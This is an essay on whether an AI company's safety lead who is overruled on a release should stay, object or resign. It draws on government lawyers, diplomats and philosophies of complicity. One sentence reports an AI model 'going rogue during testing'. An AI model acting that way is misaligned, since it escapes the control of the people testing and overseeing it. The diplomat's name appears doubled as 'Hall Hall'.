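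Wood wrote to ministers whenever he saw them getting the law wrong. In January 2003 Straw told the American vice-president that Britain would be "OK" if it tried for a second resolution and failed, and Wood replied that Britain could not lawfully use force on that basis. Straw wrote back, "I note your advice but I do not accept it." He called international law an uncertain field, with no court to settle such questions, and said he had gone ahead against legal advice at the Home Office and won.

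Wood told the Iraq Inquiry (2010) that this was probably the only time a minister had rejected his advice in such terms. He thought the government should be more careful to stay within the law, not less, when no court would test its legal argument afterwards. The same reasoning applies to a model release that no outside body has to approve.

Straw's refusal didn't settle the question, because the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, had the final say on the law. The Foreign Office lawyers understood that Goldsmith agreed with them. On 7 March he advised that there was a reasonable case for using force without another resolution, but that getting one would be safest. Within a week he had decided that the case for going ahead without one was stronger. Straw later told the Iraq Inquiry that he had considered Wood's advice carefully, but he disputed that a department's own lawyer could decide what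 was lawful when the Attorney General hadn't. He also maintained, in a memorandum to the inquiry, that there were two views of how to read the resolution.

Goldsmith, a more senior lawyer with authority over the question, had overruled Wood and Wilmshurst. The equivalent at an AI company would be a head of safety who agrees with the lead for months, then changes position the week before the launch. Wood and Wilmshurst both complained that the government had formally asked Goldsmith for advice far too late. Wilmshurst thought that by March, with forces already deployed, Goldsmith could hardly have called the war unlawful without giving Saddam Hussein a huge public relations advantage. A company puts similar pressure on its safety reviewers if it announces a launch date before they have finished.

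### Why Wilmshurst left

Wilmshurst started to consider leaving when she read Goldsmith's advice of 7 March. On the morning of 18 March, the day the House of Commons endorsed the invasion, she asked for early retirement after almost 30 years in the Foreign Office. If that wasn't possible, she wanted her letter to count as her resignation.

In her resignation letter, which the BBC published two years after she sent it, Wilmshurst (2005) told Wood that she could not "in conscience" go along with advice that the invasion was legitimate. She believed that an unlawful war on this scale amounted to the crime of aggression. She cited the negotiations on that crime, due to resume at the International Criminal Court later in the year, as an example of work she could no longer do. In a written statement to the Inquiry, she explained that staying would have meant supporting the government's position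 at international meetings.

She also told the Iraq Inquiry (2010) that she had doubts about how Goldsmith had reached his view. He had relied on British and American accounts of what French diplomats had said in private, without asking the French. He had also accepted that a second resolution was the safest route, and she thought a government about to invade and occupy another country should take it. But she said that a civil servant's job is to implement decisions, and that one who doesn't want to has the right to leave.

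Wilmshurst's reasons were about her own work and conscience, and she left fairly quietly. Her resignation became a powerful public signal largely because journalists obtained her letter. The government at first refused requests for it. Hansard, the record of Parliament, shows that the government released the letter in March 2005, after the Guardian had printed extracts, but left out two sentences about legal advice. Channel 4 News obtained the missing passage, in which Wilmshurst wrote that Goldsmith had earlier led her office to believe he shared its view. Straw told the Commons that resigning had been "an honourable course". The Independent's *Wilmshurst* reports that she said nothing for nearly seven years and then received spontaneous applause at the Inquiry.

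### Why Wood stayed

Wood considered resigning when Wilmshurst did, but decided to stay. He didn't criticise her choice, because he thought each person should answer questions of conscience for themselves.

Wood accepted that Goldsmith had the right to settle the government's legal position, and thought the department had to act on that position once Goldsmith had given it. It also mattered to him that ministers would not have gone to war if Goldsmith had advised against it. He doubted that every other government would have taken the law so seriously.

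Wood's work after the invasion differed from what Wilmshurst expected hers to be. He never had to defend the decision at length or in a personal way. He worked on the conduct of the war and then on the duties of an occupying power, which raised difficult questions that government lawyers worked on together for months. From about May 2003 the Foreign Office had a lawyer in Baghdad almost continuously. Wood led about 27 lawyers in London, and he believed that a series of resignations would have disrupted their work even more than one did.

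Wood did have a small part in presenting the case for war. On 16 March he spent most of the day at Goldsmith's office, where lawyers were drafting the public explanation of why the invasion was legal. His memory of the day was hazy, but he thought he had probably made editorial suggestions, and he took one document back to the Foreign Office for typing. He saw this as a different job from advising, because a government lawyer gives an honest opinion before a decision and helps to defend the client's decision afterwards.

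A safety lead can't rely on that distinction as easily. People know that a government's lawyers will argue its side, but they read a system card as a report of what the tests found. Lawyers also dispute how far the distinction applies. Windsor (2019), in *The special responsibility of government lawyers and the Iraq inquiry*, argues that a legal adviser's special responsibility for upholding the law continues after ministers have decided. If so, Wood took on further duties by staying, and Goldsmith's ruling didn't release him from them.

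Wood and Wilmshurst agreed about the law, so much of the difference between them was in the work each would have to do next. A safety lead in the same position could list the tasks of the coming months. Wilmshurst's reasons apply if most of those tasks involve telling people that the release was justified, and Wood's apply if most involve catching and stopping misuse. Wilmshurst also had a firmer case for leaving than most leads will have, because she believed the invasion was wrong in itself, however it turned out, while a lead usually objects to a risk that may never cause harm.

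### Hall Hall and the Brexit talking points

Hall Hall resigned over what the British government wanted her to say about Brexit, although she could accept Brexit itself. From September 2018, her job at the embassy in Washington was to explain it to Americans. She didn't support leaving the European Union, but voters had chosen it, and for the first year she felt no conflict.

That changed after Boris Johnson became prime minister in July 2019. She thought the official talking points now played down the harm Brexit would do to businesses and to the peace process in Northern Ireland. In September she submitted a formal complaint listing the passages she believed broke the civil service's rules on integrity and impartiality. The Foreign Office replied within weeks that a career official, rather than a political adviser, would from then on give the text final approval.

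The talking points got a little better, but Johnson and other ministers kept using the old lines. When she briefed American audiences, they asked why the prime minister was telling them something different. She resigned in December after 33 years as a diplomat, calling her position "untenable professionally, and unbearable personally".

She had stayed through something similar before. As head of human rights at the Foreign Office from 2004 to 2006, she worried that Britain was using information other countries had obtained by torture, and she and her staff drafted what she calls "weaselly" statements for ministers. She wrote to Straw about it and he came to reassure her, but neither he nor anyone else gave her a clear answer. She never thought of resigning, because she believed that she could do more good by arguing from inside and that the decision belonged to ministers.

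She helped to produce misleading statements in both jobs, so concern for honesty alone can't explain why she left only the second. By her account, 2019 was different because trust between ministers and officials had broken down and further objections would achieve nothing. A safety lead could similarly ask when the company last corrected a public statement because a member of staff objected.

Refusing to sign might have been enough if the talking points had been a small part of Hall Hall's work, but her main job was explaining Brexit. A lead who mostly writes system cards would be in the same position, while one who mostly runs tests could decline to write a misleading card and keep doing useful work.

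### Leike and Robinson at OpenAI

Jan Leike ran OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, until he resigned in May 2024. In posts on X quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and that the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He said that safety culture had come second to products.

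Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team with him, had announced his own departure a couple of days earlier and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. The two safety leaders left in the same week, but people could tell how different their messages were only by reading what each had said.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a related complaint in October 2026, when he explained his departure in an essay for The Atlantic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He thought OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, but that this was no longer good enough as its models grew more capable. He pointed to the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was sprinting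 from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. It shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, which is evidence against the view that it launches models regardless of concerns.

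Leike and Robinson both objected to priorities or culture, and neither said he was leaving because the company had overruled him on one release. Outsiders find complaints about priorities or culture hard to check, and a company can answer them with a list of improvements. A lead who resigned in the invented case could make a narrower claim, that the safeguards had failed four times as often as the company's own limit allowed. But an account of the culture can explain what a single test result can't, such as why the same people keep losing the argument.

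### Who takes over

Defenders of implementing point out that a departing lead's successor may care less about the risk. Hall Hall worried about this before she resigned. The objection is serious if the lead has been the main person insisting on good tests and the chief executive would prefer someone easier to persuade.

The successor might also be just as careful. All the Foreign Office lawyers who dealt with the question agreed with Wilmshurst about the law, so her resignation didn't leave the advice to less careful lawyers. A lead can often find out who would take over, recommend someone, and leave the successor a record of which safeguards failed and what the company promised to do about them. If the most likely replacement is a capable deputy who shares the lead's concerns, this objection is much weaker.

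However, a company can lose more than one careful person. Suppose only 3 of its 10 safety staff would object to the next release, and all 3 resign over this one. Nobody at the next meeting will object, and the chief executive may take the silence for agreement. Leike seems to have seen this problem. He ended his posts by telling OpenAI's remaining employees that they could make the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them, though someone who stayed could fairly reply that he had left them the harder job.

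Defenders of resigning answer that staff who stay whatever the company does give managers little reason to worry about their objections. People who leave can also come back, as Bryan O'Connor did at NASA. When he said his objection to the STS-121 launch was nowhere close to a reason for resigning, people could believe him because his earlier resignation had shown where his limit was.

### Leaving in the middle of a release

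If the lead resigns on launch day, the added monitoring may start late or badly, and exhausted colleagues will have to take it over. A resignation can also hurt them personally. Carne Ross, a British diplomat who resigned over Iraq in 2004, told Hall Hall that resigning implies that your colleagues "are part of a lie". Few of his colleagues contacted him afterwards.

Sometimes the work protects people so directly that even someone who strongly objects should delay resigning. Chris Krebs ran the US agency responsible for the security of the 2020 election and, according to Taylor, repeatedly wanted to quit. Taylor urged him to stay until the vote was over, because the public would need someone trustworthy to tell them whether the result was sound.

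The usual reply is to give notice and hand the work over. In the invented case, the lead could spend two weeks making sure the monitors catch the eight methods that beat the safeguards, train a colleague to handle the alerts, and then leave. This means helping with the release for two more weeks. A lead who only wants to stop contributing will find that hard to accept, but most of the people the lead was worried about would presumably prefer working monitors. The lead should set the leaving date in advance, because new alerts will keep coming and could keep delaying the departure.

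### Resigning to keep one's hands clean

Critics also suspect that people who resign on principle care more about their own moral purity than about anyone the release might hurt. In their view, resigning only eases the lead's conscience and leaves the model just as dangerous.

This criticism is fair when someone could have made the release safer but left because staying felt uncomfortable. It is unfair when their job would have been to mislead the public, because refusing to do that protects the people who would have believed them. People who resign don't always feel pure, either. Ross told Hall Hall that his resignation wasn't a great act of conscience, and that he simply couldn't say one thing and do another. He called his failure to resign earlier "cowardice".

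Volker, who was the US special representative for Ukraine, thought officials should resign only if they couldn't continue in good conscience, and shouldn't expect resigning to change policy. A safety lead who agrees can resign without exaggerating what it will achieve. But the lead should also consider, as a matter of conscience, how leaving will affect other people, including whether the monitoring will still work.

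### What leaving costs

Resigning is credible partly because it is costly, but the cost also means some people can't afford to do it. Besides their salary, safety staff may lose shares they've been promised but don't yet own. If a lead's shares are worth $4 million and become theirs in equal monthly parts over four years, leaving after 18 months means giving up $2.5 million. The researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026, were both prepared to give up shares. A company could let safety staff keep receiving shares for a while after they resign on principle. More of them could then afford to leave, but outsiders would learn less from each departure.

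A lead from abroad may also need the job to stay in the country. Someone working in the United States on an H-1B visa normally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find a new employer to sponsor them, change status or leave. If nobody resigns from a team made up largely of visa holders, that is poor evidence that they are happy with the release. Organisers of a collective resignation should not press visa holders to join.

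Duties of confidentiality usually continue after the job ends. Hall Hall was still bound by the Official Secrets Act, which has no time limit, and the Foreign Office reminded her of it when she left. The Foreign Office's security department warned Ross that he would face prosecution if he said anything publicly about his work.

AI staff seldom face criminal law of that kind, but their contracts and trade secret law still restrict what they can reveal. Even at OpenAI, which no longer bans criticism by departing staff, a former lead might be free to say that the safeguards were too weak but not that they failed 8 times in 100.

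A lead who is considering resigning should first press for an honest system card, because anyone can discuss figures that the company has published. Reporting a concern to California's Attorney General is safer before resigning, since SB-53 is written to protect employees. Before signing a severance agreement, the lead should ask an independent lawyer what it would stop them from saying.

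## How far the safety lead is responsible for the release

Whether a safety lead should resign depends partly on how responsible the lead is for the release. Suppose that a month after the launch in the invented case, someone uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The attacker is most to blame. But the chief executive approved the release, the lead set up the monitoring, an engineer gave customers access, and dozens of other people trained, tested and sold the model, so each of them can blame the others.

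### The problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson, the critic of the ethic of neutrality, named this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group, because both ignore what each person did.

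Thompson instead proposed a test for individuals. Under it, people are responsible for an outcome only if something they did or failed to do helped to cause it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's later book, Dobel (1988) points out that Thompson's standard of causation is deliberately weak. Someone counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without their act or omission.

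The chief executive in the invented case plainly meets the test. The release would not have happened without the approval of the chief executive, who had read the result and was free to wait, since fear of losing customers to a competitor is pressure but not compulsion.

The engineer who switched on customers' access also helped to cause the release, but had never seen the failed test. Ignorance excuses someone only if it was reasonable. Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. An engineer who checked that the release had the usual approvals has probably done enough. One who heard colleagues discussing a failed test and chose not to ask about it has a weaker excuse.

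The safety lead knew more than the engineer and had less power than the chief executive. The lead's objection did not help cause the release, but the lead's work setting up the monitoring may have, if the chief executive would not have launched without it. Such work can make a release possible as well as safer. By Thompson's standard, the lead is also one of the causes if they decided not to send the board a letter that would have stopped the launch.

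The answers also depend on how precisely one describes the outcome. Nobody at the company could have foreseen an attack on that hospital on that day. But the company also launched with safeguards that failed four times as often as its limit allowed, and only a few people decided on that outcome. Thompson makes this point about the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, where it is hard to name one person who caused the environmental damage but much easier to find those who skipped the usual precautions on the well.

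Responsibility comes in degrees. In Dobel's summary of Thompson's view, people who fight a policy are less responsible for it than those who pushed it, and people with more knowledge or power are more responsible than those with less. What someone did in an earlier job can count too. Thompson blamed Abe Beame, the mayor during New York City's fiscal crisis, for accounting practices that had helped to cause it, because Beame had earlier been the city's controller and budget director. He didn't blame Beame for the measures he had to take as mayor. Similarly, a safety lead who agreed last year to a test schedule with no time for repairs is partly responsible for the deadline that caused this year's objection to fail.

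### The replaceability argument

A lead who is asked to help with the launch may think that refusing is pointless because a colleague would do the work. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the same work equally well.
2. The outcome will therefore be the same whether or not I do it.
3. It is wrong to do something only if it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been.
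4. It is therefore not wrong for me to do it.

A stronger version of the argument replaces the first premise with the claim that the other person would do the work worse than the lead. Its conclusion is that the lead ought to take part, and much of the case for implementing the release depends on this version.

The first premise is a factual claim that people often accept too easily, since a lead can seldom be certain that refusing would change nothing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that refusing would persuade the chief executive to wait for the repair, and that the repair would reduce the chance of a $500 million attack by two percentage points. Refusing would then prevent $500,000 of expected damage, even though it would probably achieve nothing. The lead has to weigh this against whatever harm a less careful replacement would do in the other 95% of cases.

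Bernard Williams's 1973 essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism" describes a case in which the factual premise is true. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George objects that he opposes such weapons, the colleague replies that the work will continue without him, and that the man who would otherwise get the job has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

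If only outcomes matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this answer left out George's integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is, and a theory that requires him to drop it whenever other people's plans make that useful doesn't account for this. Williams also thought that each of us is especially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people will do if we refuse.

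Williams valued integrity, but he accepted that the outcome can outweigh a person's deepest commitments when many lives are immediately at stake. In his companion case, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot 20 villagers. If Jim shoots one of them, the captain will let the other 19 go. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, though he objected to anyone who found the decision easy.

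George would reduce the harm partly by doing his job with less enthusiasm than his rival, whereas a safety lead who stays to run the monitoring reduces harm by doing the job as well as possible, and needn't hide anything from the employer. This makes it easier for the lead to stay without losing integrity. But a lead whose task is to reassure customers is closer to George, because the lead objects to doing that job well.

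The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the same excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He took outcomes more seriously than Williams did, but thought that people who use the excuse often overlook side effects. Taking the job may make it easier for others to take similar ones, and may gradually change what the person who takes it is willing to do.

Glover also attacked the idea that a very small contribution counts for nothing. In his example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The bandits later feel guilty, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit claims to have harmed nobody. But the villagers still go hungry. If 100 employees each make a small contribution to a dangerous release, they can't all escape responsibility because no single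 contribution mattered.

The bandit example doesn't refute every form of the replaceability argument, because each bandit does take 100 beans, whereas a replaceable engineer may add no harm. Thompson's weak standard is hard to apply here, because if any of ten engineers would have switched on the model, the release would have happened without any particular one of them. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on the 1980 article, Thompson thought that "someone else would have done it" usually fails as an excuse, but may be acceptable when combined with "someone else would have done worse".

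The third premise is the most doubtful. It makes responsibility depend entirely on the difference a person makes, but many people think it is also wrong to take part in a wrong that will happen anyway. The legal philosopher John Gardner illustrates this view with a remark by the Soviet dissident Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who was willing to let the lie come into the world, but not through him. On a natural reading, the remark treats making a difference and keeping out of wrongs one can't prevent as separate parts of morality.

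In his 2000 book *Complicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people who intentionally do their part in a group's action are accountable for what the group does, whatever difference they make individually. Pauer-Studer (2018) explains complicity differently in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, arguing that it can arise because someone's professional role depends on the principles that constitute the organisation. This explanation fits a safety lead, whose work has meaning only within the company's rules for deciding what is safe enough to release. Following reasonable rules after losing an argument is ordinary professional conduct, but if the rules exist mainly to justify decisions already made, doing the job conscientiously may itself make the lead complicit.

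Kutz's view still needs a way to measure how complicit each person is. The engineer who knew nothing about the failed test intentionally helped with the launch, and so did the person who booked the launch-day video, but it would be strange to blame them as much as someone who knew about the test.

### Lepora and Goodin's four factors

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher, proposed an account of complicity in their 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise*. In a 2017 summary with the same title, they define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are all principals, and each is fully responsible for it. Someone who only overlooks or forgives a wrong, without affecting it, may not be complicit.

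The distinction between making a decision and assisting it matters if the safety lead sits on the committee that approves releases. A lead who votes to approve is helping to make the decision, while one who argues against the release and later runs the monitoring is at most an accomplice.

Four things determine how blameworthy an accomplice is:

- **Badness:** how serious the main wrong is.
- **Responsibility:** whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, and knew both that they were contributing and that it was wrong.
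- **Contribution:** how much the accomplice's act added, or might have added, to the wrong.
- **Shared purpose:** how far the accomplice wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, explains that people can be blameworthy even if they share none of the wrongdoer's purposes. Not wanting the release is therefore an incomplete defence for the safety lead. But people are to blame only if they are responsible. *What is complicity?*, a related summary, gives the example of a bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint, which contributes to the robbery but doesn't make the teller to blame for it.

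Lepora and Goodin break contribution down further, into how close the act is to the wrong, whether anyone can reverse it, whether the accomplice helped to plan the wrong, and how central the contribution was. Centrality is the share of the ways the wrong could happen, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is essential. Suppose the release was certain to go ahead, with a 20% chance that it needed the lead's signature, a 50% chance that a deputy would sign instead, and a 30% chance that the chief executive would launch without any signature. The centrality of the lead's signature is then 20%, which is more informative than "they would have done it anyway".

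The table applies the four factors to the invented case. The scores are rough, and assume that the system card is honest.

| Factor | Implementing | Continued objection | Resigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Responsibility | High | High | High for work done before leaving |
| Contribution | Moderate, partly offset by the harm prevented | Low to moderate, depending on which tasks the lead refuses | Low, limited to past work |
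| Shared purpose | Low | Very low | None |

Badness has the same score in every column because the release is the same. That score depends on whether the chief executive was wrong to go ahead. If the benefits justified the risk, the chief executive did nothing wrong for the lead to be complicit in. Someone who is only 60% sure that the release is wrong should treat complicity as a risk rather than an established fact.

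The lead knew about the failed test and could have refused the work, so the lead's responsibility is high throughout. A lead who would lose a visa by refusing has a partial excuse, which might reduce that responsibility to moderate.

The options differ most in how much the lead contributes to the release, and that depends more on the lead's tasks than on whether the lead stays. Someone who objects every week but still prepares the launch contributes as much as a silent colleague who does the same work. Resigning prevents further contributions but does not undo earlier ones, such as tests the chief executive relied on to approve the model.

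Resigning gets the best score, but that doesn't settle what the lead should do, because the factors measure blame for contributing to a wrong and don't count the attacks that better monitoring would have stopped. Lepora and Goodin accept that it can be right to contribute to a wrong in order to reduce the harm, although doing so is still morally bad in one respect. Even if staying was the right choice, the lead may owe something afterwards, such as an honest account of what happened.

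### Officials who carry out wrongs and officials who soften them

In *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), the legal philosopher David Luban distinguishes "desk perpetrators", officials who set wrongs in motion by drafting and signing papers, from "desk mitigators", who stay in their posts to make bad policies less harmful. The same person can be both, because an official can soften a policy while still carrying it out.

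Luban's examples are two lawyers in Nazi Germany. He says he doesn't regard later governments as morally equivalent to Hitler's, and a disputed software release is even less comparable. He chose an extreme case to test the political thinker Hannah Arendt's view that in politics obedience is support and that officials should have left their posts. If staying could do good even under Hitler, her advice is too simple.

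Bernhard Lösener, the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews, helped draft the Nuremberg Laws in 1935. The laws made persecution legal, and he fought for clauses that reduced the number of people they covered. He later claimed to have saved many lives. Luban thinks that he probably did save a great many, that he also drafted the laws, and that neither cancels out the other. Someone who says "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" has still done it, and may or may not deserve blame for it.

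Luban also finds several weaknesses in Lösener's estimate of the good he did, and a safety lead could make the same mistakes:

- Lösener counted people his clauses protected on paper, but that status didn't guarantee their safety. A lead might similarly count alerts when only a few of them stopped an attack.
- He assumed that his arguments had changed his superiors' minds, when they may have had other reasons.
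- He assumed that a fanatic would replace him, though his own superior was partly on his side and would have had a say in the choice.
- He described his victories and said little about the rest of his ten years in the job.

Helmuth James von Moltke, whom the Nazis executed for his part in the resistance, advised German military intelligence on international law and spent his working hours trying to prevent war crimes. When colleagues outvoted him 24 to 1 on a measure against Jews, he appealed to his superiors and persuaded them. Luban finds that he made no causal contribution to the crimes, except that his presence may have made the regime look respectable to outsiders.

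Luban concludes that staying can be right, but only for people who keep resisting and have enough room to do so. Some of that room comes with the job, and people can create more by speaking up. They also need allies, or at least colleagues who silently sympathise. Without any of these, staying means taking part in a wrong they can't reduce, and Luban agrees with Arendt that it's then time to leave.

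A safety lead who saves their influence for a more important fight may find that it never comes. James Thomson, an American official who resigned over the Vietnam War, called this the "effectiveness trap". A safety lead can guard against it by writing down in advance which decisions are worth fighting. If three such decisions pass and the lead hasn't fought any of them, the lead is probably no longer mitigating harm.

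A review of Luban's article on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, suggests that people may lose sight of their duties more easily in ordinary times, because excuses come more easily when less is at stake. This is a good reason to apply his conditions to AI companies, even though his cases are very different. A safety lead at a software launch is unlikely to feel complicit in an atrocity, and so may never ask whether the monitoring still reduces harm or has become a routine part of releasing models too early.

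*Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, a response to Luban, objects that his approach focuses too much on individuals and neglects the structure they work in. The objection also applies to safety teams. Each lead who makes a risky release less dangerous may do some good, but the company learns that it can launch with weak safeguards because somebody will always add monitoring at the last minute. A lead who looks at only one launch can't see this pattern.

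### What overruling changes

The chief executive took over some of the responsibility by overruling the lead, though many people would say all of it. The lead isn't responsible for the decision to release in the way the chief executive who made it is, and having argued against it reduces the lead's share further.

The lead's objection increases the chief executive's responsibility, whether or not it reduces the lead's own, because the chief executive might otherwise have been able to plead ignorance of the failed test. But the objection applies only to the decision to release. If the lead then sets the alarm threshold so high that the monitors miss obvious attacks, that is a new act, and the chief executive's approval of the launch doesn't excuse it.

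Thompson also distrusts leaders who publicly "accept full responsibility". He thinks they usually suffer few consequences, and that the ritual can end inquiry into what everyone else did. A chief executive who tells a staff meeting "this one's on me" may be sincere, but that gives the safety lead nothing to rely on if the model causes harm and investigators ask who knew what.

A company that overrules its safety lead and expects them to keep working on the release should at least name who made the decision, give the reasons in writing and set a date to review it. This is good management, and it is also fair to the lead, who will be working under the decision and may have to answer for that work.

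Naming the decision-maker prevents the kind of vagueness that Thompson found in the official report on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The report deliberately avoided blaming individuals. It used phrases such as "information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled", which left reformers unable to tell whose job needed to change. A release note that reads "the residual risk was judged acceptable" has the same fault. It should record that the chief executive judged the risk acceptable, when, and after reading which test.

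Companies may resist giving written reasons because the document could become evidence in a lawsuit. This is a real drawback, and some executives will respond by writing as little as possible. But a careful record, which need only be a page long, can also help them by showing that they considered the risk in good faith.

The review should have a named person in charge as well as a date. Thompson recommends appointing specific people to watch for faults in how an organisation works, so that everyone knows whom to hold responsible if the faults aren't corrected. The other duties of those appointed shouldn't conflict with this task. The American agency that oversaw drilling before the Gulf oil spill was supposed to promote the industry as well as regulate it, and the government later split the agency into three. In the invented case, the head of sales would be a poor choice to decide six weeks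 after the launch whether the monitoring works. A board member with no role in the launch would be better.

If the company provides none of this, the lead can still send the chief executive a short note recording who decided, what reasons they gave in the meeting and when the lead will raise the matter again, and ask for corrections. If the chief executive doesn't reply, that doesn't prove they agree with the note, but it makes it harder to claim later that the conversation never happened.

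### Lending credibility to the release

Safety staff can contribute to a release without working on the model. Customers and regulators can't easily check a company's tests themselves, so they may trust the tests more because the company employs respected safety staff. If they don't know that those staff objected, the lead's reputation helps to sell a product that the lead thought unsafe.

Credit-rating agencies played a similar part in the financial crisis that began in 2007. Thompson describes how their high ratings helped banks persuade investors that risky securities were safe. Some of the agencies' analysts knew that the securities were nearly worthless. The banks paid for these ratings, which brought in almost half the revenue of Moody's, one of the largest agencies, in the year before the collapse. An internal safety team depends even more heavily on the company it assesses, though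 it usually doesn't issue a public rating.

People raised the same concern about joining the first Trump administration. Clark's *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (2021) reviews the advice that commentators gave officials after the 2016 election. One warned that agreeing to serve would be a "legitimizing act". Another thought that career staff should not be tainted by policies they had no direct part in. The second view seems fair for most employees of an AI company, but it is harder to apply to a safety lead, whose job is to assess what the public is worried about.

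The best evidence about such staff is a 2023 study by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. These workers described gaps between what their companies had promised, what teams did and what resulted. They struggled to get ethics prioritised when everything revolved around product launches. Their work was hard to capture in the metrics companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. Raising a problem was often a personal risk, particularly for people from marginalised groups.

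The study relies on workers' own accounts, and the researchers didn't measure whether outsiders trusted the companies more for employing such staff. It also concerns ethics work in general, some of which is harder to measure than a safeguard's failure rate. But it supports the worry that a company can have sincere staff and published principles while its launches go ahead much as before. The staff's sincerity makes the principles more convincing to outsiders, so the staff may add to the company's credibility even when they have little influence.

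A lead can reduce this effect without resigning. If the system card lists the people who reviewed the model, the lead can ask the company either to remove their name or to state that the safety review recommended a delay. Stating the recommendation gives readers more information, though a chief executive may worry that it will frighten customers and make future advisers more cautious about putting objections in writing. The lead can also decline to speak at the launch or be quoted in the announcement, which does the company little harm if its case for the release is sound.

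### The engineers' code

The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American association, requires engineers whose judgment is "overruled under circumstances that endanger life or property" to "notify their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate".

The word "shall" makes the clause a duty, which applies once the engineer has been overruled, even without proof that the employer broke the law. But the engineer must decide which outside authority is appropriate and whether a risk is serious enough to count as endangering life. In the invented case, the lead would have a good argument that the clause covered a release that might help attackers disable hospitals. The chief executive would reply that the monitoring had removed the danger.

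The code binds the society's members, and state licensing boards enforce similar rules on licensed engineers. Few AI staff belong to the society or hold an engineering licence, and American states generally don't require a licence to write software. The national body that sets the licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it after 2019, because only 81 people had taken it.

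The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society for computing professionals, tells members to report signs of risks that might cause harm. If leaders do nothing, the code says it may be necessary to blow the whistle, but it warns that misguided reports can themselves do harm. The society can expel members who break the code, but it can't stop them from working, and a safety lead doesn't have to join.

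For most AI staff, then, these codes are guidance rather than binding duties. They can still help, because a lead who writes "my profession's code asks me to report this" gives the chief executive a reason that doesn't depend on the lead's temperament or ambitions. But a code protects the person who follows it only if employers or courts respect it. If the lead refuses to work on the system card, an AI company can assign it to anyone, whereas a builder whose engineer refuses to approve a bridge may need another licensed engineer to do it.

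The better argument for following the engineers' clause is moral. The clause exists because engineers understand dangers that the public can't see, and this is equally true of a safety lead. A licensing board can't punish an unlicensed lead for staying silent, but the same people get hurt.

### Duties under Delaware company law

Company law imposes enforceable duties, but mainly on people more senior than most safety leads. Delaware law matters because many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated there.

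McDonald's shareholders sued David Fairhurst, its former global head of human resources. They alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment at the company and had harassed employees himself. In 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers, the senior executives who run a company, have a duty to watch for serious problems, as directors already did.

An officer must make a good-faith effort to gather the information needed for their own area and report serious warning signs upward. Fairhurst was responsible for staff, so his duty covered harassment. Officers usually have less of a duty to act on problems in other people's areas, but they may still need to report a sufficiently alarming sign. An officer is liable only if they acted in bad faith, for example by deliberately ignoring a known problem. An honest mistake isn't enough, even a careless one.

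The ruling allowed the claim against Fairhurst to continue, but the court dismissed the case about five weeks later. Because it found no adequate claim against the directors, it left the company's board to decide whether to sue Fairhurst. The duty exists, but shareholders can find it hard to enforce.

A chief safety officer who reports to the chief executive might well owe this duty, which would require telling someone above them if a test shows that the safeguards don't meet the company's limit. In the invented case, the lead has already told the chief executive. If the chief executive then hides the result from the board, an officer who knows about it would be wise to tell the directors, because telling only the person concealing the problem would be a poor way to report it upward.

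Most safety leads aren't officers, however. They manage a team or write the evaluations, several layers of management below the board. Employees do owe their employer some duties of loyalty and information, but the McDonald's ruling concerned officers. Whether a "head of safety" is an officer depends on the company's own rules and the person's actual authority, not on the job title alone.

The other case, Puda Coal, concerns people who leave. Puda was a Delaware company whose business was in China. According to the shareholders who sued, its chairman secretly transferred the main business to himself, and the independent directors took well over a year to discover this. They began to investigate, but management resisted and they resigned, which left the company under the control of the man they suspected.

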